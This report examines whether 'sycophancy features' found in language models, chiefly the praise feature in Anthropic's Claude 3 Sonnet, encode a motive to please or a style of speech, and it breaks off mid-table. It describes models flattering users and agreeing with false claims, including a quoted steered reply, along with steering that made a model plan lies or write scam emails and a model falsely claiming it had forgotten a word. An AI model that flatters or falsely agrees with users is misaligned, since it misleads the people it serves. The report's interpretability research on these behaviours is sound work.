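# Sycophancy features in language models: a learned motive to please, or a style of speech?

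## What is a sycophancy feature, and how would a motive differ from a style?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text will continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people's questions. Many of them have a fault that researchers call sycophancy, which means they flatter users or agree with them beyond what the model's own knowledge or judgement supports. Sycophancy features are patterns inside a model that become active around flattery and make the model flatter when researchers artificially strengthen them. It is much less clear what these patterns encode. They might be part of something like a drive to win approval, or they might be a way of talking that the model absorbed from its training text, with no aim behind it.

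*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two most common forms of sycophancy with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for the answer. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is 5. The wrong answer is sycophantic agreement. The compliment is sycophantic praise, meaning exaggerated praise of the user whether or not their claim is right. Either can occur alone. A model could call the user brilliant and still answer 6, or answer 5 without a compliment. If the user had claimed 6 and the model had said 6, that would be genuine agreement, though it could be worded the same way as sycophantic agreement.

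Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the true answer. The model agrees when *y* = *c*. The agreement is genuine if *c* = *y\** and sycophantic if *c* ≠ *y\**. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Without this condition, a model that agrees with a wrong answer because it cannot subtract would count as sycophantic.

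Outside arithmetic, sycophancy is harder to distinguish from reasonable agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the term for inappropriate agreement, since a model ought to endorse a valid claim. Their automated grader first labels how well founded the user's claim is, then sorts the response into one of seven types, which range from strong challenge to explicit validation and include omission. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, note that a user's opinion is also evidence, so a model that shifts its estimate on hearing it may be reasoning sensibly. They therefore compare the shift when the opinion comes from the user with the shift when it comes from an unnamed third party, and look for a larger shift in the user's case.

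The word "sycophancy" already suggests a motive. The Cambridge Dictionary definition, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), describes insincere praise of the rich or powerful, "usually in order to get some advantage from them". The Greek original was a name for Athenians who made false accusations for personal gain. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that this history assumes a human agent with something to gain, while AI researchers apply the word to anything from a model that backs down when asked "Are you sure?" to one that tailors its answers to an invented user profile. They would prefer a neutral term such as "agreeableness bias" when nobody has checked how people perceive the behaviour. That seems fair, because a high score on a sycophancy benchmark describes a model's outputs and doesn't show that the model acts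 out of self-interest.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

To say what a feature is, it helps to follow a sentence through a model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a plain account for philosophers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, processes the result. Both steps add something to the vector and leave the rest in place. Apart from a rescaling step, the update at layer ℓ is

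$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell}), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The running total *h* is the residual stream. Its values as the model processes a text are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model turns *h* into probabilities for the next token.

Each activation vector is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, starts from the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to one another. If that is right, researchers then have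 to recover the individual directions from activations that combine them.

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation *x* it first computes a strength for each feature *i*,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the feature directions $d_i$:

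$$\hat{x} = a + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training sets the numbers $w_i$, $b_i$, $a$ and $d_i$ so as to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature, so the network learns to represent each activation with few of them. A larger λ increases sparsity but reduces accuracy. Templeton and colleagues trained three of these networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features may not have captured up to 35 per cent of it.

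Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name a feature afterwards, largely by reading the passages that activate it most, and the name is a hypothesis. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelt variable in a Python program, so it could have been a typo detector. But it did not fire on a misspelling in ordinary English, and it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, so "errors in code" was the better name. A label such as "sycophantic praise", which the same team gave to another feature, needs the same sort of checking before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the model's psychology.

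The other half of the check is steering, which means changing the activations along a direction while the model runs to see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues mostly steer by clamping, or fixing one feature at a chosen value. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its observed maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped the code-error feature to a high value on a program without bugs, the model invented an error message. These results show that the direction influences what the model writes, which a list of activating passages cannot show. They are weaker evidence of what the feature does at the strengths it reaches in normal use.

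There is a simpler way to get a direction. Collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. To steer with it, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The researcher picks the behaviour in advance, so the method can find only what somebody thought to label. Opinions differ on whether this method is better than sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues built difference-in-means directions from the same few examples they had used to find their features, and in most cases could not steer with those directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which difference-in-means steers better than sparse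 autoencoders. The number of examples may explain much of the difference in results.

### Where a habit or an aim could come from

In pretraining, the first of two main training phases, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token in enormous amounts of existing text. That text is full of flattery. Templeton and colleagues remark that the model was surely trained on countless stories of "sycophantic yes-men", and they would expect it to form features for them for that reason alone.

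In the second phase the developer trains the model on judgements of quality. People, or other AI systems, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model on these choices, so that it gives each answer a score *r*. A standard assumption is that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

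$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The language model then practises on prompts, and the training procedure shifts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation does without the separate reward model. It uses the same comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this phase.

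If judges sometimes prefer the answer that flatters them, both procedures will pass that preference on to the model, but neither determines what inside the model produces the flattering answer. As long as the judges like compliments, a model with a fixed habit of complimenting people earns the same reward as a model that works out what its judge would like, so the reward does not favour either one. The two can be told apart only in situations that training did not contain, or by examining the mechanism directly.

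### What a motive can mean without experience

Whether a model has a motive to please is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every philosophical theory of belief and desire explains them through internal representations and dispositions to act. They think language models do well on the criterion of internal representations. The evidence on dispositions to act is still open, and they think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for "it is promoting this goal" to be the best explanation of them.

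Other writers take a similar line. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the psychologists' definition of motivation, a process that starts, guides and sustains goal-directed behaviour, and studies it through how well models perform and how much effort they display. Atwell and colleagues treat a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it states when asked, and make no claim about what underlies them. Not all philosophers accept that behaviour settles the matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays. A version that considers only behavioural and cognitive dispositions would allow that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalists, who think it matters how humans fill the role, might disagree because such systems work so differently inside.

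This report uses "motive" in a modest sense. A model has a motive to please if some internal state tracks whether the person or system judging it will approve, that state influences what the model does, and the model acts differently when something different would win approval. The last condition matters most. Two shop assistants might both tell customers that a coat suits them, one because the staff manual says to and the other to make the sale. Most customers would see no difference between them. With a customer who distrusts compliments, however, only the second would say that the colour is wrong but the cut is good.

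### Two readings and four tests

On the motive reading, a sycophancy feature is part of a learned aim to win approval by whatever behaviour will work. On the register reading, the feature encodes a way of speaking, learned from text, with no aim behind it. In linguistics, a register is a variety of language that suits an occasion, such as legal prose, baby talk or a courtier's flattering speech. The two readings lead to different predictions in at least four cases.

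| Test | Motive reading | Register reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flattery activates the feature? | Chiefly the model's own, as it is about to please someone | Anyone's, including one story character flattering another |
| How much does one feature cover? | Praise, false agreement and withheld criticism, however worded | Obsequious wording, and little else |
| What changes when it is turned up? | What the model asserts, where a different claim would please | Tone and vocabulary, while the facts stay as they were |
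| What happens when the evaluator's tastes change? | The behaviour follows: bluntness for someone who likes bluntness | The flattery goes on regardless |

The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to dialogue in which one character fawns on another, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero. These examples are only weak evidence that the feature represents a style, because Templeton and colleagues took them from text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the model's own flattery had little chance to appear. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether the feature also becomes more active just before the model flatters a user. Activity on fiction would not rule out a motive either, since a mechanism for pleasing people might use the same representation that recognises flattery in others. A feature that stayed quiet on Nero's courtiers but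 became active when the model was about to indulge the user would be stronger evidence of a motive. Atwell and colleagues' comparison between a user's opinion and a third party's would suit this test well, with the feature's activation measured in place of the model's stated probabilities. They warn that a single outside opinion may itself hint at what the user thinks, so the control would be slightly contaminated.

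Withheld criticism is the hardest case for the view that a sycophancy feature tracks a style of speech. If a user shows the model a business plan with an obvious hole and the model doesn't mention it, a feature for fawning phrases has nothing to activate on. With praise, the danger is that a researcher finds a feature for certain adjectives and mistakes it for something broader. Vennemeyer and colleagues guard against this by varying the phrasing and adding lookalikes. In their data, "terribly effective" counts as sycophantic praise and "perfectly adequate" does not.

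Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, test whether a model represents giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion in the same way. They borrow the idea of double dissociation from cognitive science, where the best evidence that two processes are distinct is that either can fail while the other still works. In Gemma-3-12B the difference-in-means directions for the two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). In Llama-3.1-8B the figure is −0.11. The answer can therefore differ between models, so a result in one should not settle the question for all.

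A single feature for every kind of sycophancy would be good evidence that sycophancy is a motive, but several separate features would be only weak evidence against it, because one motive could act through many features. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, treats open praise and quieter kinds of validation as expressions of one tendency to affirm users, while accepting that praise and agreement are separable inside the model.

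If a feature controls only a manner of speech, turning it up should leave the model's arithmetic unchanged. The model might call the user a genius, but it should still answer that 18 − 12 is 6. If the answer changes to 5, the feature affects more than style. Some cases are harder to interpret because the compliment implies a factual claim. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the praise feature, Claude stopped correcting a user who claimed to have coined an old saying. This changed what the model asserted. But it is hard to gush over someone's originality while mentioning that the saying is not theirs, so a strong enough style could suppress the correction without any aim to please. Questions where the praise and the fact are independent, such as subtraction, make a cleaner test.

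Changing the tastes a model might be trying to please, then checking whether its behaviour follows, is the test that bears most directly on the definition of a motive. It is also the easiest to run badly. One way to run it is to retrain the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, and compared it with versions trained under instructions that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasis, so the behaviour did modestly follow the judge's tastes. But retraining changes the model's weights, and it would alter a habit with no aim behind it just as readily as a motive.

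A better design leaves the weights alone and changes only what the model has been told about its judge. The same team came close to this in a test across 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation involving a different persona also raised agreement, which should not happen if the models were only tailoring their answers to the user. A long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered agreement slightly. Part of the effect therefore looks like a response to any personal, chatty context. These experiments measured only outputs, not features.

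A model that turns blunt for a reader who prefers bluntness would not show whether its sycophancy feature is a motive or a style, because following a stated preference is ordinary helpfulness. If the feature is a motive to please, it should stay active while the model is being harsh to someone who enjoys harshness, and turning it down should make the model less inclined to oblige. If the feature becomes inactive as soon as the compliments stop, it was tracking the compliments.

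### Possibilities outside the two readings

A feature might represent the concept of flattery rather than a motive or a style. The model needs that concept to follow a novel, recognise an insincere review or explain the word to a child. Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A concept feature would respond to discussions of flattery in dry academic prose, whereas a style feature should not. Clamping a concept feature to several times its normal maximum could still make the model flatter people.

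The feature may instead belong to a habit triggered by certain cues. A hesitant "I think the answer is…", or a proud mention of one's own poem, might trigger agreement or praise the way a sneeze triggers "bless you". Such a habit can change what the model asserts, so it would pass the assertion test, and it can be specific to the model's own replies. It would fail when the evaluator's tastes changed, unless training had also produced a habit suited to the new tastes.

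The feature could also mark a trait of a character. Training teaches the model to play a helpful Assistant, and eagerness to please may be part of that character. This possibility makes the two readings harder to separate than the other possibilities do, because characters have motives of their own. A model that plays a courtier convincingly will have him flatter a vain king and speak plainly to a king who despises flatterers, because courtiers behave that way in the books it learned from. The four tests, applied to outputs alone, could not distinguish that performance from a motive of the model's own.

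## What did Anthropic find in Claude 3 Sonnet, and what does it show?

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024, eleven weeks after the model came out. It reached arXiv only in May 2026, after Anthropic had released several newer models, so the results may not hold for current ones. The study is still a good place to start because it directly demonstrates that turning up one feature makes a deployed model flatter someone.

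The team studied the finished, finetuned assistant, but they trained their autoencoders on text that resembled the model's pretraining data. Neither that text nor their example passages contained "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogue. This hardly matters for a feature about bridges, but it might for sycophancy, because the features in a dictionary depend on how often concepts appear in the training text. When the team checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the frequently mentioned ones usually had their own features and the rare ones usually did not. They estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had only about 12 million, since some 65 per cent of its 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

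If Claude has an internal state that arises only when it is working out how to please a user, that state might hardly ever occur in the autoencoder's training text, and the autoencoder would then be unlikely to learn a feature for it. The absence of such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't exist. The dictionaries of features have large gaps even for ordinary knowledge. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. However, the dictionaries did work on some material that was absent from their training text. Features learned from text alone also responded to pictures of the same things.

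### How the team searched for features

There were too many features to read through, millions in all, so the team searched for particular ones. Their main method was to write a prompt about a concept, find the features that responded most strongly, and read a label that another model had generated for each. The strongest responses often came from features for punctuation or syntax. To filter these out, the team used several prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and dropped any also active on "negative" prompts about something else. They also looked at features whose directions were close to that of a known feature. Another method, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's choice of one next word over another.

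Templeton and colleagues don't say which method they used to find the praise feature, though an appendix implies that one or two example texts were enough. Searching with samples of flattery finds features that respond to flattery in text, so it would miss a feature that made Claude flatter people but didn't respond to flattery in text. Attribution could find such a feature because it starts from the model's output. The team used attribution to find features that contribute to Claude's refusals of harmful requests, but they report no such analysis of a flattering reply.

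### Three features and the text that activates them

The study mentions a "variety" of features related to sycophancy and prints example passages for three. The first, 34M/19922975 (the prefix gives the dictionary), is labeled "empathy / 'yeah, me too'". Most of its passages look like film subtitles in which one speaker claims to have something in common with another, such as being an orphan or having braces. The lines aren't fawning, and nothing suggests that they are false. They would be sycophantic only if the speaker had invented the shared experience to be liked, as Claude would be doing if it told a teenager that it also wore braces. In an appendix, the team files this feature under "Deception and social manipulation", but that is the researchers' interpretation, and the passages do little to support it.

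The second is the sycophantic praise feature, 1M/847723. Besides the toast to Nero, the passages that activate it most strongly include "Your wisdom is unquestionable" and a minion's reply to "your Czarness". Some of the praise is in the third person, as when a speaker calls a man handsome, elegant, strong and powerful, so the feature responds to more than compliments addressed to the listener.

The third feature, sarcastic praise (34M/19415708), activates on mockery. Several of the passages that activate it look like posts on the technology forum Hacker News, in which one user tells another that his massive intellect is wasted there or begs for more of his amazing market insight. One line of dialogue reads "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!"

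The team found a separate feature for sarcastic praise. The sarcastic forum posts use much the same vocabulary as real flattery, so a feature that responded only to words such as "genius" and "amazing" should activate on both. The separate feature suggests that Claude's activations carry some information about whether the speaker means the compliment. But the two features come from different dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues don't report whether the sycophantic praise feature also activates on the sarcastic posts. If it does, "effusive compliments" would be a better name for it.

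Dictionary size makes sycophancy features hard to count. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern the team calls feature splitting. The praise feature comes from the smallest dictionary, and a larger one might divide it into features such as courtly flattery and gushing thanks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by an outside researcher who also works on sparse autoencoders, reports that only 7 of the 22 safety-related features the team listed from the smallest dictionary had a counterpart in their list from the largest. A commenter replied that nobody had claimed the lists were complete, and bet at 80 per cent confidence that a proper search would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The commenter is probably right about the lists. Either way, whether one feature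 covers a given range of flattery depends partly on the autoencoder.

The study also lists two features related to pleasing people that the team did not put under sycophancy. One (34M/31749434) responds to obviously exaggerated descriptions, especially of products in advertisements. The other (34M/21750411) is labeled "influence / manipulation". Its passages include career advice on staying on a boss's radar, a remark about saying anything to get into someone's good graces, and a question about how to get back on a bureau chief's good side. These passages describe people trying to win approval, so the feature is closer in subject to a motive to please than the praise feature is. It could still merely represent the concept of seeking approval. A useful experiment would test whether this feature activates alongside the praise feature while Claude is flattering a user.

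### The "Stop and smell the roses" experiment

The experiment demonstrating the praise feature uses a single message, in which a user claims to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asks what the model thinks of it. Because the message combines a false claim with a request for an opinion, the model can give both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise in the same reply.

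Without steering, Claude answers that the phrase is "a very old and well-known idiom" that goes back to at least the 1800s, and explains what it means. It ends kindly, saying that the user didn't invent the saying but that it is a good one. This reply is the control, and it shows that the model has the relevant fact and, at least on this occasion, corrects the user.

The team then ran the same message with the praise feature clamped to five times its maximum. The reply now starts with "Your new saying", which accepts the false claim, and calls the saying brilliant. It credits the user with "a gift for profound statements", predicts that the phrase will go down in history, and ends with "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!" The reply no longer mentions the phrase's real history. By the definitions used so far, it contains both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement.

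Templeton and colleagues call the feature 1M/847723 both when they introduce it and when they describe this experiment, but the label above the steered reply is 1M/844723. The second number looks like a typing error, since the surrounding text plainly describes one feature.

Anthropic called the steered reply "flowery deception" in its public announcement of the study. The reply is untrue, but deception usually implies an intention to mislead, and the experiment offers no evidence of one. Anthropic also introduced the feature by citing its earlier work on models that match a user's beliefs instead of telling the truth. Those models agree with the user, whereas the passages that activate this feature are compliments. Later experiments have found that praise and agreement can be steered separately, so it is risky to assume that this feature represents sycophancy in general.

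The study's appendix has a similar result. The team built difference-in-means directions from a few examples and compared steering with them to clamping the matching features. The two methods steered the model about equally well for "agreement", but only clamping worked for "sycophancy". With so few examples the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with praise and agreement having different directions in this model too.

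### What clamping can establish

Clamping is a simple operation. The team splits the activation *x* into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error that is left over. They set the strength of one feature, *j*, to a chosen value *c* in the reconstruction, then add the error back unchanged. The result is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature's natural strength and $d_j$ is its direction. In the roses experiment *c* = 5*m*, where *m* is the highest strength that the feature reached anywhere in the autoencoder's training text. On a token where the feature would normally be off, this pushes the activation by 5*m* along the praise direction. Even on the most fawning passage in that whole body of text, the push would be 4*m*. The later layers of the model then process a state that nothing in the training text came near to producing.

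Templeton and colleagues say they usually had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary use several related features are often active together. If that is right, ordinary flattery probably comes from a group of features at moderate strengths, and the roses experiment imitates the group by pushing one feature beyond its normal range. The experiment would then show that the praise feature can produce flattery, but not that it is the usual cause.

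The team clamped the feature at every token, including the user's words, so the model's activations resembled those for extravagant flattery even while it was reading a plain question about a saying. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so it may have answered with flattery because its later layers processed the conversation as if it were already flattering. Anthropic recognised this problem in a follow-up on the same model, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), and suggested steering only the tokens of the model's own response. Nobody has reported repeating the roses experiment that way on Claude 3 Sonnet.

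Other clamping experiments in the original study help to show how much weight the roses result can bear.

| Feature | Clamped to (multiple of its maximum) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | Revealed a word that it normally claims to have forgotten on request |
| Addition | 5 | Gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its working notes, to lie to the user |
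| Errors in code | −5 | Predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were absent |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The most useful comparison is with the addition feature, which responds to functions that add numbers. When the team clamped this feature while Claude was processing a program that multiplies, Claude gave the wrong answer and explained that the function returns the sum. A feature with nothing resembling a motive behind it had made the model state a falsehood and justify it fluently. Clamping the praise feature also replaced a true statement with a false one, but that change alone is not evidence that the feature has an aim behind it.

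The team write that the hatred feature is not evidence that the model would say racist things in normal operation, and that clamping it amounts to forcing the model to do something training taught it to resist strongly. The same caution applies to the praise feature. In the roses experiment, the unsteered model corrected the user, so the team produced flattery where the model would ordinarily have been honest, rather than explaining a case where it would ordinarily have flattered.

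A more informative control would have been to run the same message with the advertising feature clamped to five times its maximum. If the reply sounded like an advertisement and also dropped the correction, losing the correction would be a general effect of forcing exuberant language on the model. If the reply praised the saying lavishly but still mentioned that it was old, the praise feature would have to be doing something more specific. Tests at one, two and three times the maximum, and over many samples instead of one, would also help.

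Five months later Anthropic examined whether steering in general changes behaviour reliably on quantitative tests or only in a few chosen examples. The follow-up measured 29 features from the largest dictionary. For all 29, steering between −5 and 5 times the feature's maximum activation left the model's score on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) roughly level. Outside that range the score fell sharply. The roses experiment was at the edge of that range and the steered reply was fluent, so steering probably had not simply broken the model.

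Other results in the follow-up are less reassuring. In the original study, Templeton and colleagues had warned that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating text suggests, but they had seen no evidence of this. The follow-up found some. Turning a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the rate at which the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the context that activates it.

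The praise feature is named for the text that activates it. One example shows that its effect at high strength matches the name, but nobody has reported what else it changes. Turning it up might also make Claude less likely to refuse a request or more likely to endorse a political opinion. A motive to please would predict such effects, since agreeing with people and obliging them are ways to win their approval. But these could also be off-target effects with no aim behind them, and telling the two apart would need tests with no connection to compliments.

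The follow-up came close to testing this. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists the 29 features, including the "yeah, me too" feature and two separate features for agreement, but not the sycophantic praise feature. The evaluations covered social bias, opinions on abortion and immigration, and general and medical knowledge. None of them presented the model with a user's false claim, so they did not measure sycophancy for any of these features.

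Durmus and colleagues also compared steering with plain instructions. The model chose the anti-abortion option 83 per cent of the time when they told it to answer as someone generally opposed to abortion, and about 13 per cent when they told it to answer as a supporter of abortion rights. Like steering, instructions had side effects on unrelated topics. An instruction to fawn over the user would presumably also make Claude call the user a genius, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had a standing desire for the user's approval. Clamping is a more direct intervention, but the same objection applies, because it also imposes behaviour from outside.

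### Does the name fit at ordinary strengths?

To check whether feature names fit, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages for each of four features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations almost always matched the name, while weak ones matched less well. The team chose those four features because they were easy to interpret, and did not report scores for the praise feature. The evidence for that feature's name is its top passages and the one steering example.

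*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside researcher, objects to naming features in this way. By Anthropic's own ratings, a typical passage that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and by the researcher's rough reading of the graph, less than a tenth of the feature's activations are strong enough for the name to fit. The post compares such names to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and a commenter on the post similarly said that removing small activations damages the model's predictions less than removing large ones.

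Both sides have a point, but for sycophancy the objection is the more serious one. Everyday sycophancy is mild, as when a model calls an ordinary question excellent or an average essay compelling. If the praise feature is active in such replies at all, it is probably at a small fraction of the strength it reaches for Nero. The feature's name is least reliable at these low strengths, which are also the furthest from those the team used for steering.

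Even a clear signal in that range would not show that the feature causes anything. In two worked examples unrelated to flattery, the team removed each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the model's next word. The correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12. In one example, a question about where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played, the California feature ranked 97th in activity across the prompt but was among the five that mattered most. So even if the praise feature were active during a flattering reply, some weakly active feature might be causing the flattery instead.

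A decisive version of the experiment would start with replies in which the model flatters someone without intervention. Such replies are fairly common in newer models. *Sycophantic Praise* reports more praise than warranted in 15.1 per cent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0 per cent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher could regenerate the flattering replies with the praise feature set to zero throughout and count how many still flatter. If most of the flattery vanished, the feature would be driving ordinary sycophancy. If most of it remained, the model must have other ways of producing it. Templeton and colleagues removed features in this way for their reasoning examples but did not report doing so for praise.

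### Why the feature would exist anyway

The team's own caution is that nobody should find these features surprising, given all the yes-men in the pretraining text. Let *E* be the discovery of a praise feature, *M* the motive reading and *R* the register reading. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two readings after the discovery:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(R)}.$$

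If a model that had read all those stories would contain the feature whether or not it had a motive to please, the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely move. The roses result moves them a little more. Both readings predict lavish praise when the feature is set to five times its maximum. The model also dropped its correction, which fits the motive reading slightly better, though the addition feature shows how easily clamping alone can produce a false statement.

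Anthropic made a similar distinction in its announcement, writing that the feature's presence "doesn't mean that Claude will be sycophantic, but merely that it could be". The company added that finding the features doesn't reveal how the model uses them, because researchers still have to trace the circuits, the connections through which features act on one another. The circuit matters more than the feature for the question of motive. The praise feature would look like part of a mechanism for pleasing people if it took its input from features that represent what the user hopes to hear, but like a style of speech if its input came only from earlier flattery in the text.

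Templeton and colleagues think the more interesting question is when the features activate. Among other studies, they propose using features to detect whether finetuning has made an undesirable behaviour more likely. This would be a good test of where the praise feature comes from. The autoencoder method also works on the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. A researcher could run both versions of the model on the same conversations and compare the praise feature's activity just before each reply. Equal activity would suggest a style learned from the pretraining text. A rise after finetuning would suggest that training on people's preferences had led the model to use the feature more, but it would not settle whether the model had learned an aim or a habit.

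### How the feature fares on the four tests

The study does not establish whose flattery activates the praise feature, because none of its example passages shows an assistant addressing a user. Templeton and colleagues did examine the model's own replies when they asked Claude to forget a word. It cannot do this, but by default it claimed that it had. This is fairly close to sycophancy, because the model tells the user that an impossible request has succeeded. The team looked at which features were active immediately before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum, or clamping another that represents openness and honesty, made the model admit the truth. They do not mention the praise feature in this case, and it may have been inactive because the false reply contained no compliments. If it was, that would count against the idea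 that the feature represents a general aim to give people what they ask for.

The test of breadth also favours a narrow interpretation. The team found praise, sarcasm, empathy and agreement under separate labels, and every published passage for the praise feature is openly effusive. None shows someone tactfully leaving out a criticism, and none is a dry discussion of flattery, which a feature for the concept might be expected to pick up. Other features in the study respond to both examples and discussions of a concept. The one for security vulnerabilities, for instance, is active on insecure code and on abstract discussions of insecurity. A handful of passages from the top twenty can't rule out weaker responses to tactful omissions or dry discussions, but these passages fit a style of speech better than a concept or a strategy.

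In the roses experiment, turning the feature up changed a claim of fact, as the motive reading predicts, but the compliment depended on that claim. The study doesn't include a test like the subtraction question, where the praise and the fact are independent.

No experiment in the study varies what the user would like to hear. The user in the roses example gives no sign of enjoying grand compliments, and someone hoping for honest advice could just as easily ask "What do you think of it?" A simple variant could add a sentence in which the user says that flattery annoys them and that they want to know if the phrase is already in use. The researcher would have to leave the feature unclamped and record its natural activity, because clamping holds it at the same value whatever the user wants, and the model would probably flatter them regardless.

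### What activates when users ask Claude about itself

One set of results comes from Claude's own side of the conversation. The team asked it "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?", and collected the features that responded most strongly across them, leaving out those that also responded to a question about the weather. The first feature on their list is 1M/620196, which responds when someone says "I'm fine" or gives a positive but insincere answer when asked how they are.

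A feature for pleasant insincerity is active just as the model is about to talk about itself. The questions provide a simpler explanation for this than a motive to say what people like to hear. People often answer two of the four with "I'm fine", and a feature learned from such exchanges in ordinary text should respond to them whoever is answering. The other features on the list include ghosts, androids, being trapped, characters who realise that they are fictional, and employees in service jobs. Read literally, the list would imply that Claude believes it is a ghost, so the insincerity feature is weak evidence of a motive to please.

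Templeton and colleagues urge caution about all of these features. It is unclear how the model uses them, and they suggest that the use may be innocent. For example, a model might draw on features for emotions while telling a user that it has none. The feature for insincere replies could have a similar role. People usually answer "How are you?" with a cheerful stock phrase, and Claude has to represent that answer when a user asks the question, even if it goes on to explain that it is a computer program.

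## Are praise and agreement one thing inside a model?

A model can please a user by confirming a wrong sum or by calling the user brilliant. If a single learned aim to win approval caused both behaviours, they should share some internal mechanism. Strengthening that mechanism would increase both false agreement and praise, and removing it would reduce both. If the model had instead learned a gushing style of speech and a separate habit of agreeing with users, its praise and agreement would vary independently.

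Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They sorted replies by whether the model gave the user's answer and whether its answer was right.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
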